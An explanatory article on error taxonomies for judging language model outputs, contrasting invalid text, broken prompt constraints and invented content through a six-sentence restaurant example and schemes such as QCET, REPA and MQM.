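# Error taxonomies for language model outputs: invalid text, broken task constraints and invented content

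## Three ways a generated text can fail

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. To judge how well it writes, people must at some point read its output and record the errors. An error taxonomy is the list of error types, each with a definition, that they use to do this. Researchers have made many such lists for translations, summaries, chatbot replies and descriptions of data. *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2022) compared 22 of them and found little agreement on how many error types to include, with the number ranging from 4 to 39.

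Most failures in generated text fall into three broad kinds: the text is badly formed, it is well formed but doesn't do what the prompt asked, or it contains claims the prompt doesn't support. A single quality score hides these differences. For example, a model that describes the right restaurant in clumsy sentences may score the same as one that fluently describes the wrong restaurant, even though the two descriptions aren't equally useful to someone looking for dinner.

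### What a rater holds the output against

An output is invalid if it breaks the rules of its language or format, for example if it contains broken grammar or structured data that a program cannot parse. Someone who knows those rules can find the error without seeing the prompt.

A constraint violation is a failure to meet any of the prompt's requirements for the task, the format, the length, what to cover or what to leave out. A rater needs the instructions to find one.

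Invented content, or an addition, is anything in the output that the source content does not support and the task did not call for. The source content is the facts or text that the prompt supplies for the output to convey, so the rater has to check each claim in the output against it.

Researchers already sort faults by what the text is compared with. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) reduces the criteria from three surveys of published evaluations to 111 standard ones. The names used in published evaluations were unreliable. Of three papers that all reported "fluency", one meant grammatical form, one meant grammar plus correct logic, and one hardly defined it. The taxonomy therefore first divides criteria by what the evaluator needs to look at: the output alone, the output and the input, a set of target outputs, or something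 outside the system, such as a user or a body of world knowledge. Judging grammaticality requires only the output, while judging "Absence of Additions" also requires the input. Belz and colleagues point out that a grammatical sentence can still be wrong or nonsensical.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, includes a question that draws a similar distinction. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) applies a similar split to current Russian-language models, considering the text by itself, against the user's query and against external sources.

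The QCET scheme splits constraint violations across more than one category. It puts output length among the criteria for the output alone, along with whether the output is the right type, for instance whether a question generator produced a question. It puts coverage of the input's topics elsewhere. This makes some sense, since a rater can count the words in a sentence without seeing anything else, but only someone who has read the prompt knows that the limit was 12. Treating constraint violation as its own category means separating the prompt's instructions from the material it supplies.

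A claim can be true and still count as invented if nothing in the prompt supports it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that additions which the source neither supports nor contradicts may come from correct outside knowledge and can even make a text more informative. They add that most of the literature still treats such additions with caution because readers cannot check them against the source.

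### One record, six sentences

Suppose the prompt supplies a record with three fields: the name is The Mill, the food is Italian, and the price is moderate. The instruction is to write one sentence of at most 12 words that mentions every field. Here are six possible outputs.

| Output | Text | Words | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Mill is a moderately priced Italian restaurant. | 8 | None |
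| B | The Mill is moderately price Italian restaurant. | 7 | Invalidity |
| C | The Mill is an Italian restaurant. | 6 | Constraint violation |
| D | The Mill is a moderately priced Italian restaurant by the river. | 11 | Invented content |
| E | The Mill is a moderately priced French restaurant. | 8 | Hard to place |
| F | The Mill is a moderately priced Italian restaurant by the river, loved by families. | 14 | Invented content, and over the limit |

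B lacks an article and has "price" for "priced". A reader would spot both errors without seeing the record, and B includes all three of the record's facts.

C is good English and everything it says matches the record, but it omits the price, and the instruction was to include every field. The omission is a fault only because of that instruction. If the task had been just to write a sentence about The Mill, C would be fine. Belz and colleagues similarly note that a check for omissions does not suit a system that writes highlights for holiday accommodation, because highlights are not supposed to convey everything in the input.

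D mentions every field and stays within the limit, but no field supports "by the river". According to Huidrom and Belz, an ideal description of data conveys all and only the input content. Neither text meets this standard, because C omits some of the input and D adds to it.

A counts as clean, although a very strict rater could call "restaurant" an addition because the word isn't in the record. Under the guidelines for image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but they don't mark "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. A named place with a cuisine and a price level is very probably a restaurant, so the same standard allows the word in A.

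E is hard to classify. It is grammatical and short, and it mentions a name, a cuisine and a price, but it gives the cuisine as French when the record has Italian. A rater could log a constraint violation, because the sentence omits the recorded cuisine, or invented content, because nothing in the record supports "French", or both. Huidrom and Belz call this a replacement and note that it can also be seen as an omission plus an addition, so E could count as one error or two.

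F breaks the length limit because of its invented details. Removing either "by the river" or "loved by families" would leave 11 words. The broken constraint and the invented content have a single cause, but a scheme that scores each category separately will penalize the model for both.

The example is small but realistic. Ji and colleagues show two outputs much like D and E, both generated from a record of the moderately priced Pickwick Hotel. One puts the hotel in San Diego, and the other puts it in a high price range. The same faults appear in the human-written descriptions in E2E, a long-used dataset that pairs restaurant records with descriptions. In an example from *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022), a description leaves out that the food is English, adds a city-centre location and changes a moderate price to a cheap one. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019)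 reports that up to 40% of the E2E data has missing or extra information. In that paper's experiments, systems omitted information more often than they invented it.

Annotators can count different types of error separately. For *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (2022), they checked 100 examples and kept a separate count of hallucinations, omissions, grammar errors, redundancies and incorrectly merged facts.

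### When the task leaves the content open

Content counts as invented if the source does not support it and the task did not call for it. The second condition hardly matters for The Mill, because the record determines what the sentence should convey. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) calls this kind of task "directed" generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input. Examples include translation, summarising and describing data. In open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, the input limits what the output can be but still leaves much of it open.

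If the instruction were "write the opening sentence of a story set at The Mill", the river in D would no longer count as an invented-content error, because the prompt asks for invention. The sentence could still be ungrammatical or exceed a 12-word limit, since grammar and length limits apply to fiction as much as to data.

One response is to sort the prompts in advance. *EMTeC* (2024), a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading machine-generated texts, divides its prompts into unconstrained ones, where the output can be neither "right" nor "wrong", and constrained ones, where the model can hallucinate. The division isn't clean, because some of the constrained prompts supply five key words and ask for a text based on them, which requires adding nearly everything in the text. Dialogue is another in-between case. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is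 very low in summarising and data description but higher in conversation, especially open-ended conversation, where users also want to be engaged. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) acknowledges a "gray zone" for creative writing.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), annotators made 13,280 blind judgments of outputs from 79 models and accepted about one fifth of the unsupported content as allowed by the task. The rate ranged only from 18.7% to 22.8% across kinds of content, a spread that chance could easily produce. A more detailed list of kinds of addition would therefore probably not help raters decide which ones to accept, and they have to judge each addition by what the task allows.

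### Fluency and adequacy

Machine translation has long been evaluated with two separate scores. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) traces them to the 1966 ALPAC report, whose evaluation method was based on "intelligibility" and "fidelity". The names still used, fluency and adequacy, appeared in the translation programme of the US research agency ARPA in the early 1990s.

ARPA first tried panels of professional translators, who graded each output as if a human translator had produced it. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that the programme gave this up because it was very hard to get enough experts to commit a week or more, and harder still to get them to reach a consensus. The programme then split the judgment into two parts and gave both to ordinary English speakers.

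White and O'Connell's *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* describes the 1993 round, in which eleven native speakers of American English rated translations for fluency and adequacy. For fluency, they scored each sentence from one to five, where five meant a perfectly formed English sentence. For adequacy, they compared the translation under test with an expert translation divided into bracketed fragments of roughly 5 to 20 words. They scored each fragment from one to five by how much of its meaning they could find in the translation under test. White and colleagues stress that raters judged fluency without reference to the correct translation, and so without knowing whether the content was accurate.

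To judge adequacy, raters checked how much of the expert's content appeared in the output, but nobody asked them to check for content that the expert's version lacked. If we applied this method to The Mill, using the record in place of the expert translation, C would lose marks for omitting the price, while D would get full marks for both adequacy and fluency, as A would.

That gap probably mattered less when bad translations looked bad. Koehn and Knowles documented the change in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They trained older statistical systems and newer neural ones on five very different bodies of text (law, medicine, IT, the Koran and film subtitles), then tested each system on all five. One test sentence was the German for "Look around you." The statistical system trained on medical text returned "Schaue by dich around." The neural system trained on the Koran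 returned "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical output is obviously broken, but a reader who doesn't know German would see nothing wrong with the neural one. Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural systems outside their training domain "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency".

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical systems were mostly adequate but not fluent, while neural systems were mostly fluent but not adequate. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) explains why fluent but inadequate output is worse. Users can readily judge fluency but typically cannot tell whether a translation is adequate, so a fluent wrong translation may lead them to a false conclusion.

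An ARPA rater would have given "Take heed of your own souls" a one for adequacy, the same score as a blank page. Researchers needed another category to record that the system had made something up, and they named it hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts how the term, which first meant text unsupported by the input, came to cover factually wrong text as well. Adequacy and fluency also remain in use, and the rating instructions in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) call for two scores from 0 to 100, with fluency assessed "regardless of accuracy". Neither score was designed to measure constraint violations, since the ARPA systems received a text to translate and no further instructions, and so had few constraints to violate.

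### Human raters and model judges

White and colleagues warned that judgments of a translation's correctness are highly subjective, even among experts. Evaluators therefore often have several people score the same outputs independently and report how well they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Some studies report rank correlation. In *Lost in Translationese?* (2023), pairs of annotators scored fluency and adequacy from 1 to 4, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.5 for each, which the paper counts as moderate agreement.

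A model judge is a language model prompted to score or label another model's output. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 46% of the 2025 papers used model judges and 43% used human evaluation. Across all years, only 37.4% of the papers that used a model judge checked it against human judgments. In a hand-annotated sample, the judges agreed with human ratings moderately well on overall quality but poorly on fluency, with a median correlation near or below 0.4.

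Low agreement between raters can come from unclear guidelines rather than careless reading. Two raters may both see that "French" is wrong in output E, but one records a missing cuisine as a constraint violation, while the other records an invented cuisine as invented content. Unless the guidelines say which to record, the raters will be counted as disagreeing even though they understood the sentence in the same way.

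## Rating each criterion on its own scale

An evaluation can keep different kinds of failure apart by asking raters a separate question about each and reporting the scores separately. A criterion is the aspect of quality that one of these questions covers, together with its definition.

Rating each criterion on its own scale takes little effort, because a rater reads the text and picks a point on the scale without having to find or name individual errors. For *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), six college students rated English and Chinese sentences that a system had generated from formal representations of meaning. The evaluation used only a 25-question survey on fluency and another on adequacy for each language.

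The method also covers qualities that don't belong to any particular part of a text. A summary can consist entirely of correct sentences and still be badly organised. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, quote the instructions from a 2005 summarisation competition, under which a summary "should not just be a heap of related information". A rater can judge whether a summary meets this standard, but would struggle to mark the specific words that make it fail.

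Separate scores show where a system is weak. In *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024), raters compared English descriptions of data by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with those by the best system from a 2020 competition. They scored fluency, additions and omissions separately, and the systems differed significantly only on omissions. Someone trying to improve the weaker system would know to work on omissions, which they could not have learned from a single quality score.

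All this depends on the criteria meaning what their names suggest, and often they don't.

### One name, several meanings

Belz and colleagues build on a 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues, who found more than 200 names for what raters had assessed in 165 papers with human evaluations of generated text. After they grouped the criteria that measured the same thing, 71 were left, so about two thirds of the names were redundant.

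The reverse problem is one name with several meanings. Belz and colleagues matched the three papers that all reported "fluency" to standard criteria:

| Paper | What it meant by "fluency" | Standard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (2020) | No definition beyond the name | Fluency, tentatively |
| Van de Cruys (2020) | Grammatical and syntactically well formed | Grammaticality |
| Pan and colleagues (2020) | Follows the grammar and makes logical sense | Grammaticality and Coherence |

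Suppose a system wrote "The Mill is a restaurant. The Mill is Italian. The Mill is moderately priced." This text would get full marks under Van de Cruys's definition of fluency, but a rater who took fluency to mean that the text flows well would mark it down.

To work out what an evaluation measured, Belz and colleagues look at the criterion's name, its definition and the question that raters answered. If these conflict, they go by the question. They ignore experimental details, such as the number of participants, and consider only what would make one system better than another. For example, one study timed eight people booking flights through a dialogue system, and another timed 200 people using two search algorithms. Both measured Task Completion Speed, because in both the better system is the one that lets people finish sooner.

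### The QCET taxonomy

This work produced QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy). The conference paper lists 114 criteria, drawn from 933 evaluation experiments, and the later, longer version lists 111. Belz and colleagues kept a criterion only if they found a published evaluation that used it. When they checked 120 recent papers against their list, they needed to add only 19 criteria, which they take as a sign that its coverage is reasonably good.

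Three questions determine where a criterion belongs. The first is the one already described, what the evaluator compares the output with.

The second is the type of quality being rated. Correctness criteria rest on errors that a rater can count, so a perfect output has no errors. Goodness criteria, such as fluency or humanlikeness, are matters of degree, and nobody can state in general what a perfect score would require. Features are neutral properties such as complexity. Simpler text is better if the task is to simplify, but it may be worse in a story, and sometimes the best system comes closest to a requested level.

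The third question is whether the evaluator judges the form of the output, its content or both together.

The answers give each criterion a code. Grammaticality is QOC-f-1, where QO stands for quality of the output in its own right, C for correctness, f for form, and 1 for first in its group. The faults in the restaurant example fit into the taxonomy as follows.

| Fault | QCET criterion | Compared with | Type of quality | Aspect |
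|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | Grammaticality | Nothing | Correctness | Form |
| Missing fact | Absence of Omissions | Input | Correctness | Content |
| Invented fact | Absence of Additions | Input | Correctness | Content |
| Missing keyword | Inclusion of Keywords | Input | Correctness | Form |
| Wrong kind of output | Correctness of Outputs | Nothing | Correctness | Both |
| Wrong length | Output Length | Nothing | Feature | Form |

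QCET covers invented content with Absence of Additions. This criterion applies only where Absence of Omissions also applies, typically when the output should convey everything in the input and nothing else. It suits The Mill but not a story written around five keywords, where the writer has to add material. QCET therefore has a keyword criterion with no matching criterion for additions.

Two separate criteria cover invalid text. Native speakers judge Grammaticality, while Adherence to Syntactic Rules is rated by comparing an output with a formal grammar, as a program does when it checks whether structured data parses.

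QCET splits constraint violations across several categories, so anyone who wants a score for them has to combine several criteria. Length isn't a correctness criterion in QCET. Under Output Length, either longer or shorter outputs can count as better, depending on the evaluation. QCET does have a criterion for hitting a requested size, but it measures the output's size relative to the input's, so a fixed word limit doesn't quite fit there either.

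### Which criteria researchers use

Yang and colleagues used QCET to count what researchers measure. Language models extracted 7,418 different wordings of criterion names from papers published between 2020 and 2025. A model then assigned each wording to a QCET criterion, but at least 5,111 had no strong match on the first attempt. Yang and colleagues added six criteria to the taxonomy, including engagingness, creativity and absence of toxic content, and ran the weak matches again. Two annotators checked a sample of 155 assignments and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

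These were the five most common criteria for each kind of rater, with the number of papers that used them.

| Rank | Human raters | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluency (806) | Correctness of Outputs (480) |
| 2 | Relevance to Input (805) | Factual Truth (465) |
| 3 | Factual Truth (778) | Relevance to Input (438) |
| 4 | Correctness of Outputs (694) | Coherence (279) |
| 5 | Coherence (630) | Consistency with Input (260) |

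Fluency ranks first for human raters but isn't in the top ten for model judges. Absence of Omissions is in both top tens, while Absence of Additions is in neither. Researchers probably look for invented content under broader headings, such as consistency or factual truth.

Over the six years, dialogue researchers asked human raters to judge fluency and informativeness much less often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to modern models being better at both. Studies that used models as judges added helpfulness and absence of toxicity as criteria. In summarisation, human raters increasingly checked for omissions and factual truth, and rated fluency and informativeness less often. The criteria changed less in machine translation, where fluency is still one of the most frequent.

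Some of the naming problem remains in these counts, because the model that assigned the wordings saw only each criterion's name, not its definition. A paper that reported "fluency" but measured grammaticality would still count towards Fluency. The problem is more serious for constraint violations. "Faithfulness" and "instruction-following" both count towards Consistency with Input, although the first usually concerns source content and the second concerns instructions. Yang and colleagues also excluded instruction following as a task because they considered it a measure of compliance, not text quality. Their figures therefore can't show how often researchers check whether outputs meet the prompt's requirements.

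Automatic metrics are even more loosely connected to criteria. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand, and two annotators agreed in only 21% of 183 cases that the paper had stated what a metric measured.

### Putting a criterion to a rater

If the question decides what an evaluation measures, its wording and what the rater can see while answering matter more than the criterion's name. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, students judged the fluency of sentences before they saw the reference text that gave the intended meaning. They then judged how much of that meaning each sentence included, and the instructions included a reminder that this "is not a question of fluency".

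Researchers also have to choose the number of points on the scale and describe them. For *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020), 20 trained raters used separate four-point scales for fluency and grammar, with a description of every point. This is more guidance than raters often get, but the descriptions overlap. On both scales, the lowest point is for sentences whose meaning people cannot understand, so such a sentence would tend to score one on each, whatever the cause.

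*Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) had untrained crowd workers rate texts on a seven-point slider. High fluency meant the text was "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". QCET treats these as three criteria, and a rater who thinks a sentence is grammatical but stilted has no obvious way to answer. However, the study also showed raters all the systems' outputs for the same input together, in random order and with a human-written text among them, which earlier work had found makes ratings more consistent.

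Even when the question is clear, raters may let one criterion affect their rating of another. One text in that experiment included the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", and raters may well have lowered their fluency ratings because of such errors in meaning. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports the reverse effect, with grammar influencing ratings of meaning.

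For countable errors, a yes/no question is often enough. In WebNLG 2023, a competition in describing structured data, raters saw the data and the text and answered "is all of its content expressed in the Data expression?" For *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* (2022), participants answered one question about information in the text but not in the table, and another about information in the table but not in the text.

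Yes/no questions are quick and leave little room for raters to use the scale differently, but they don't record how many errors an output contains. Output D has one invented detail and F has two, but both get the same answer. Yes/no questions also suit some criteria better than others. "Does this text contain a grammatical error?" has a definite answer, but to answer "Is this text coherent?" each rater has to decide how coherent a text must be to get a yes.

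### Any error counts: REPA

In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) applied a yes/no standard to ten types of error in Russian text. They collected 1,003 user queries and had two of six language models respond to each. Three native speakers compared the two responses on request following, factuality, repetition, code-switching (slipping into another language), relevance, harmfulness, fluency, contradiction, sudden interruption and refusal. They also chose the response they preferred overall.

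For each error type, annotators had four options: A is better, B is better, both are good or both are bad. A single error made a response bad, and further errors made no difference, so the four options are equivalent to a yes/no answer on whether each response contains the error. However, the wording of some questions conflicts with this rule. Annotators judged repetition by which response "contains fewer repetitions", so if one response has a single repetition and the other has five, the first is better according to the question, but both are bad under the rule.

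At least two of the three annotators chose the same option in the following share of cases.

| Judgment | Two or more annotators agreed |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness, contradiction, refusal | 100% |
| Sudden interruption | 98.9% |
| Repetition | 96.5% |
| Fluency | 96.2% |
| Code-switching | 95.6% |
| Relevance | 90.4% |
| Factuality | 89.3% |
| Overall preference | 89.0% |

These figures overstate agreement because they aren't corrected for chance. Three people choosing at random among four options would produce at least two matching answers 62.5% of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when errors are rare. If each annotator independently chose "both are good" 95% of the time, two or more would agree on it in about 99% of cases, even if they never agreed on which responses were faulty. Harmful responses and refusals may well have been rare, so 100% agreement on them is weak evidence that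 the questions were clear. The lower figures for factuality and relevance are more informative because they show that annotators sometimes split three ways.

The separate judgments did show differences between models. Under Elo, a rating method borrowed from chess, Llama2-13b-chat came first on overall preference, but Mistral-7B-Saiga came first on fluency, contradiction, harmfulness and refusal. A different rating method put a third model, ruGPT-3.5-13B, first on fluency, so the rankings on individual criteria are not very reliable.

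Pugachev and colleagues also tested eight model judges on 20 queries per error type, using only queries on which the human annotators had all agreed. They scored the judges by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each of the four options equal weight. The best score was 56.3 for factuality but only 13.6 for fluency and 8.5 for contradiction. The samples were small and today's models are much stronger, but the gap is a reason to validate a model judge on each criterion separately.

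REPA's definitions are also lenient by the standards of The Mill. Pugachev and colleagues told the model judges that a fluency error is a critical grammatical error that may hinder comprehension, and that a response fails on request following if it is unrelated to the query. B's grammatical errors don't make it hard to understand, so it would probably pass on fluency. C leaves out the price but is still related to the query, so it would pass on request following. REPA also has no error type for content that the source doesn't support. Its factuality criterion concerns whether a claim is true, and "by the river" might be true.

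### Scoring the six outputs

For The Mill, three yes/no questions cover grammar, omissions and additions. Their answers are as follows.

| Output | Grammatical? | No omissions? | No additions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B ("moderately price") | No | Yes | Yes |
| C (no price) | Yes | No | Yes |
| D ("by the river") | Yes | Yes | No |
| E ("French") | Yes | No | No |
| F (river and families, 14 words) | Yes | Yes | No |

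The first four rows work well, with one fault producing one "no". E gets two for a single mistake, because "Italian" is missing and "French" is an addition. F gets only one "no", although it contains two invented details and exceeds the word limit, because the additions question doesn't count details and no question covers length.

Counting facts doesn't solve the problem with E. In *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, raters listed the entities in each sentence and calculated two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of entities in the text that are also in the table, and recall (R) is the share of entities in the table that are also in the text. They combined these into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). If each field value and each invented detail counts as an entity, the outputs with content errors score as follows.

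| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| D | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| E | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| F | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |

This separates D from F, but E now scores worst of the four because the method counts its one wrong word twice, lowering both precision and recall. A wrong cuisine may well be worse for a diner than an invented river, but the formula doesn't measure how much an error matters to diners.

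Another option is to ask a separate question about facts that the output tries to convey but gets wrong. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* asked participants whether a text was "factual" (it adds nothing to the table), "accurate" (it has no mistakes in details such as names and numbers) and "complete" (it includes all the important information). E's mistake belongs under accuracy, but a literal-minded rater would also notice that "French" isn't in the table and "Italian" isn't in the text, and E would lose marks on all three. The extra question helps only if the guidelines also tell raters to record a wrong value only under accuracy.

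## Marking each error and giving it a label

When raters answer separate questions, output E can lose marks on three of them for one wrong word, while F gets a single "no" for two invented details. Span annotation avoids both problems. A rater marks each span, or exact stretch of text, that contains an error and labels it with a category from a list. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, record each annotation as a start point, an end point, a category and sometimes a reason. A rater would mark "French" once in E, and "by the river" and "loved by families" as two errors in F.

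The main advantage of marking errors is that anyone can trace a score back to particular words. With only an accuracy score of 3 out of 5, a developer has to reread the system's outputs to find out what went wrong. If raters have also marked "by the river" and a dozen similar phrases, the developer can see that the system invents locations. Disagreements are easier to investigate too, because raters can look together at the words they marked differently, while scores of 3 and 4 may not tell them where they differ.

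Other people can also reuse the marks. *Experts, Errors, and Context* argues that every quality score depends on a judgment about errors, whether or not the rater writes them down. Once raters have recorded the errors, the publisher of a restaurant guide could penalize wrong prices heavily and awkward phrasing lightly without having anyone reread the texts.

Having to mark errors may also stop raters from penalizing text that is merely unusual. For one translation in that study, linguists had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could. The raters in the original competition put it last of ten. Professional translators who marked spans put it third, ahead of every machine translation. A separate group of professionals who gave each segment a single rating also put it third, so the raters' expertise probably explains much of the difference.

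### Omission, addition or substitution

Span annotation counts E's mistake once only if the list has a suitable label for it. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) looked for labels that researchers already agree on. They collected 15 annotation schemes, each with between 5 and 45 error types: ten for translation, three for summarising text or code, and two for describing data. They set aside errors of form, such as bad grammar, and errors specific to one task. They then merged types that meant the same thing, leaving 40, and very similar types, leaving 15.

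Huidrom and Belz found almost complete agreement that content errors divide into omissions, additions and substitutions. The agreement is a little weaker for substitutions. Many of the schemes had specific substitution errors, such as a word translated in the wrong sense, but they added the general category themselves to complete the taxonomy.

Each category comes with a repair test.

| Category | Definition | Repair |
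|---|---|---|
| Omission | Input content that belongs in the output is missing, and no words there are a failed attempt to convey it | Add something |
| Addition | The output has content that is not in the input and does not belong, and it is not a failed attempt to convey anything in the input | Remove something |
| Substitution | Words intended to convey some of the input convey it wrongly | Replace something |

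Adding "moderately priced" repairs C, so C has an omission. Removing "by the river" repairs D, so D has an addition. Replacing "French" with "Italian" repairs E, so E has one substitution. Removing "French" alone would leave the sentence without a cuisine, and adding "Italian" alone would give the restaurant two. The definition explicitly rules out counting a substitution as an omission plus an addition, which Huidrom and Belz had allowed in their survey a year earlier.

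The repair test alone can't settle every case. Suppose the output were "The Mill is a moderately priced riverside restaurant." Replacing "riverside" with "Italian" would repair it in one step, which suggests a substitution. But "riverside" isn't a failed attempt to state a cuisine, so by the definitions the sentence has an omission and an addition. The rater has to decide what the wrong words were meant to convey. This is easy when one cuisine replaces another, but harder with a phrase like "family restaurant".

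Under the scheme, raters mark both the input and the output and link the two marks. For C, they would mark the price in the record and an empty span in the sentence, roughly where the price should be. This way, an omission has a location even though no word in the output is wrong. For D, they would mark "by the river" in the sentence and an empty span in the record.

Huidrom and Belz label severity separately from category, because an error in any category can be major or minor. They also label separately whether the error involves a name, a number or a negation. They count repetition as a type of addition. Their taxonomy covers only content, so B's grammatical errors get no label, and it applies only to tasks where the input wholly or largely determines what the output should convey.

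### A partial test with annotators

Huidrom and Belz acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had tested the taxonomy. Huidrom later tested part of it in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Belz supervised. Fifteen annotators each marked 30 descriptions of structured data, 450 in total, from 15 systems. They found 289 omissions, 306 additions and 27 repetitions.

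Huidrom dropped the substitution category because people in early trials found substitutions too mentally demanding to mark reliably. The label that settles E therefore remains untested.

Dropping it also left annotators without a clear way to record an error like E. By the study's definitions, E has no omission and no addition, because "French" is a failed attempt to convey the cuisine. Under the step-by-step instructions, though, annotators had to mark any element of the input that the text didn't express and any content word that didn't match the input, so they would probably have marked E twice, as an omission and an addition. The totals may therefore count some substitutions as two errors.

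The study also can't show whether two people would make the same marks, because each annotator had a different set of outputs.

### How MQM turns marks into a score

The taxonomy sorts errors but doesn't assign penalties to them. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework for marking translation errors, does both. European research projects developed it between 2012 and 2018 as a general catalogue from which users select the categories they need. *Experts, Errors, and Context* set out a version for general translation, which other researchers have since adopted. Its guidelines can be applied to The Mill by treating the record as the source text and each output as a translation of it.

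Raters first mark every error in a segment, usually one or a few sentences. They make the marks as specific as possible, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. If a segment has more than five errors, they mark only the five most severe. For an omission, they can mark the missing content in the source.

They then choose a category for each error. The main ones are:

- Accuracy, which includes addition, omission, mistranslation and text left untranslated
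- Fluency, which includes grammar, spelling, punctuation and register
- Terminology, for terms that are non-standard, inconsistent or wrong for the context
- Style, for awkward phrasing
- Locale convention, for the wrong format for things like dates, names and currencies

Next, raters choose a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or is in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone. Raters can also mark matters of preference as neutral, which doesn't affect the score.

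Each error then adds a penalty.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The penalties for a segment add up to a score from 0 (perfect) to 25. Three raters scored each segment in the study, and the final score is the average across raters.

The researchers set the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced separating the systems with keeping their ranking stable when the data was resampled. MQM originally recommended 1 for minor, 10 for major and 100 for critical errors, but the researchers dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends too much on how the translation is used. The weights therefore suit ranking translation systems, but they weren't derived from how much each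 error harms a reader, and someone choosing a restaurant might well weight the errors differently.

The six outputs would receive these penalties from a single rater.

| Output | Errors | If all are minor | If all are major |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | Two grammar errors | 2 | 10 |
| C | One omission | 1 | 5 |
| D | One addition | 1 | 5 |
| E | One mistranslation | 1 | 5 |
| F | Two additions | 2 | 10 |

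E would almost certainly get 5, because the wrong cuisine would mislead a diner. D is less clear. An invented location could send someone to the wrong part of town, which would make it a major error, but a rater who saw "by the river" as decoration might call it minor. If two raters chose major and one chose minor, D would score (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7. B's mistakes are probably both minor, for a total of 2. Severity affects the scores much more than category does, because a major error adds 5 points whether it is an omission, an addition or a grammar error.

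#### Choosing one label

If one stretch of text contains several errors, raters record only the most severe. If the errors are equally severe, they choose the category that comes first in the list, with Accuracy before Fluency and Fluency before Terminology. Suppose D ended with "by teh river", which is both invented and misspelled. The rater would record only the addition, unless the misspelling was more severe. This prevents double counting, but MQM therefore undercounts fluency errors that coincide with accuracy errors.

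The rule may also give E an unexpected label. "French" fits the definition of a mistranslation, because it doesn't accurately represent the source, but also that of an addition, because the source doesn't contain it. Addition comes before mistranslation in the list, so a rater who applied the rule to subcategories would call E an addition. The penalty would still be 5, but the count of invented content would go up. Huidrom and Belz's definitions avoid this because they don't count a failed attempt to convey the source as an addition.

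#### Text too garbled to analyse

If a rater can't reliably identify separate errors in a segment, they mark the whole segment as a non-translation and record nothing else. The penalty is 25, which equals five major errors and is the worst score a segment can get.

The guidelines also allow this label for text unrelated to the source. A neural system translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", which could therefore receive the same label as a string of gibberish. The gibberish is invalid text, while the translation is fluent but invented, so anyone who wants to count these failures separately would need to split the category.

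The labels for ordinary errors are more informative. Mistranslations made up 33% of errors in the study's English-to-German translations and 42% in the Chinese-to-English ones. Additions made up less than 2% in both. Human translations were better overall but lost more points for additions than machine translations did, possibly because the translators added words to make the text read better.

### Errors with no span of their own

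A rater can mark the two invented details in F, but no particular words put F over the 12-word limit. Cutting either detail would bring it within the limit, and so would cutting "moderately priced", although that would create an omission.

MQM has a category for other issues, so a rater could mark the whole sentence and label it "too long". But that mark would overlap the two additions, and raters need to record only the most severe error in a stretch of text. If they record just the additions, F gets the same penalty whether or not the prompt sets a word limit.

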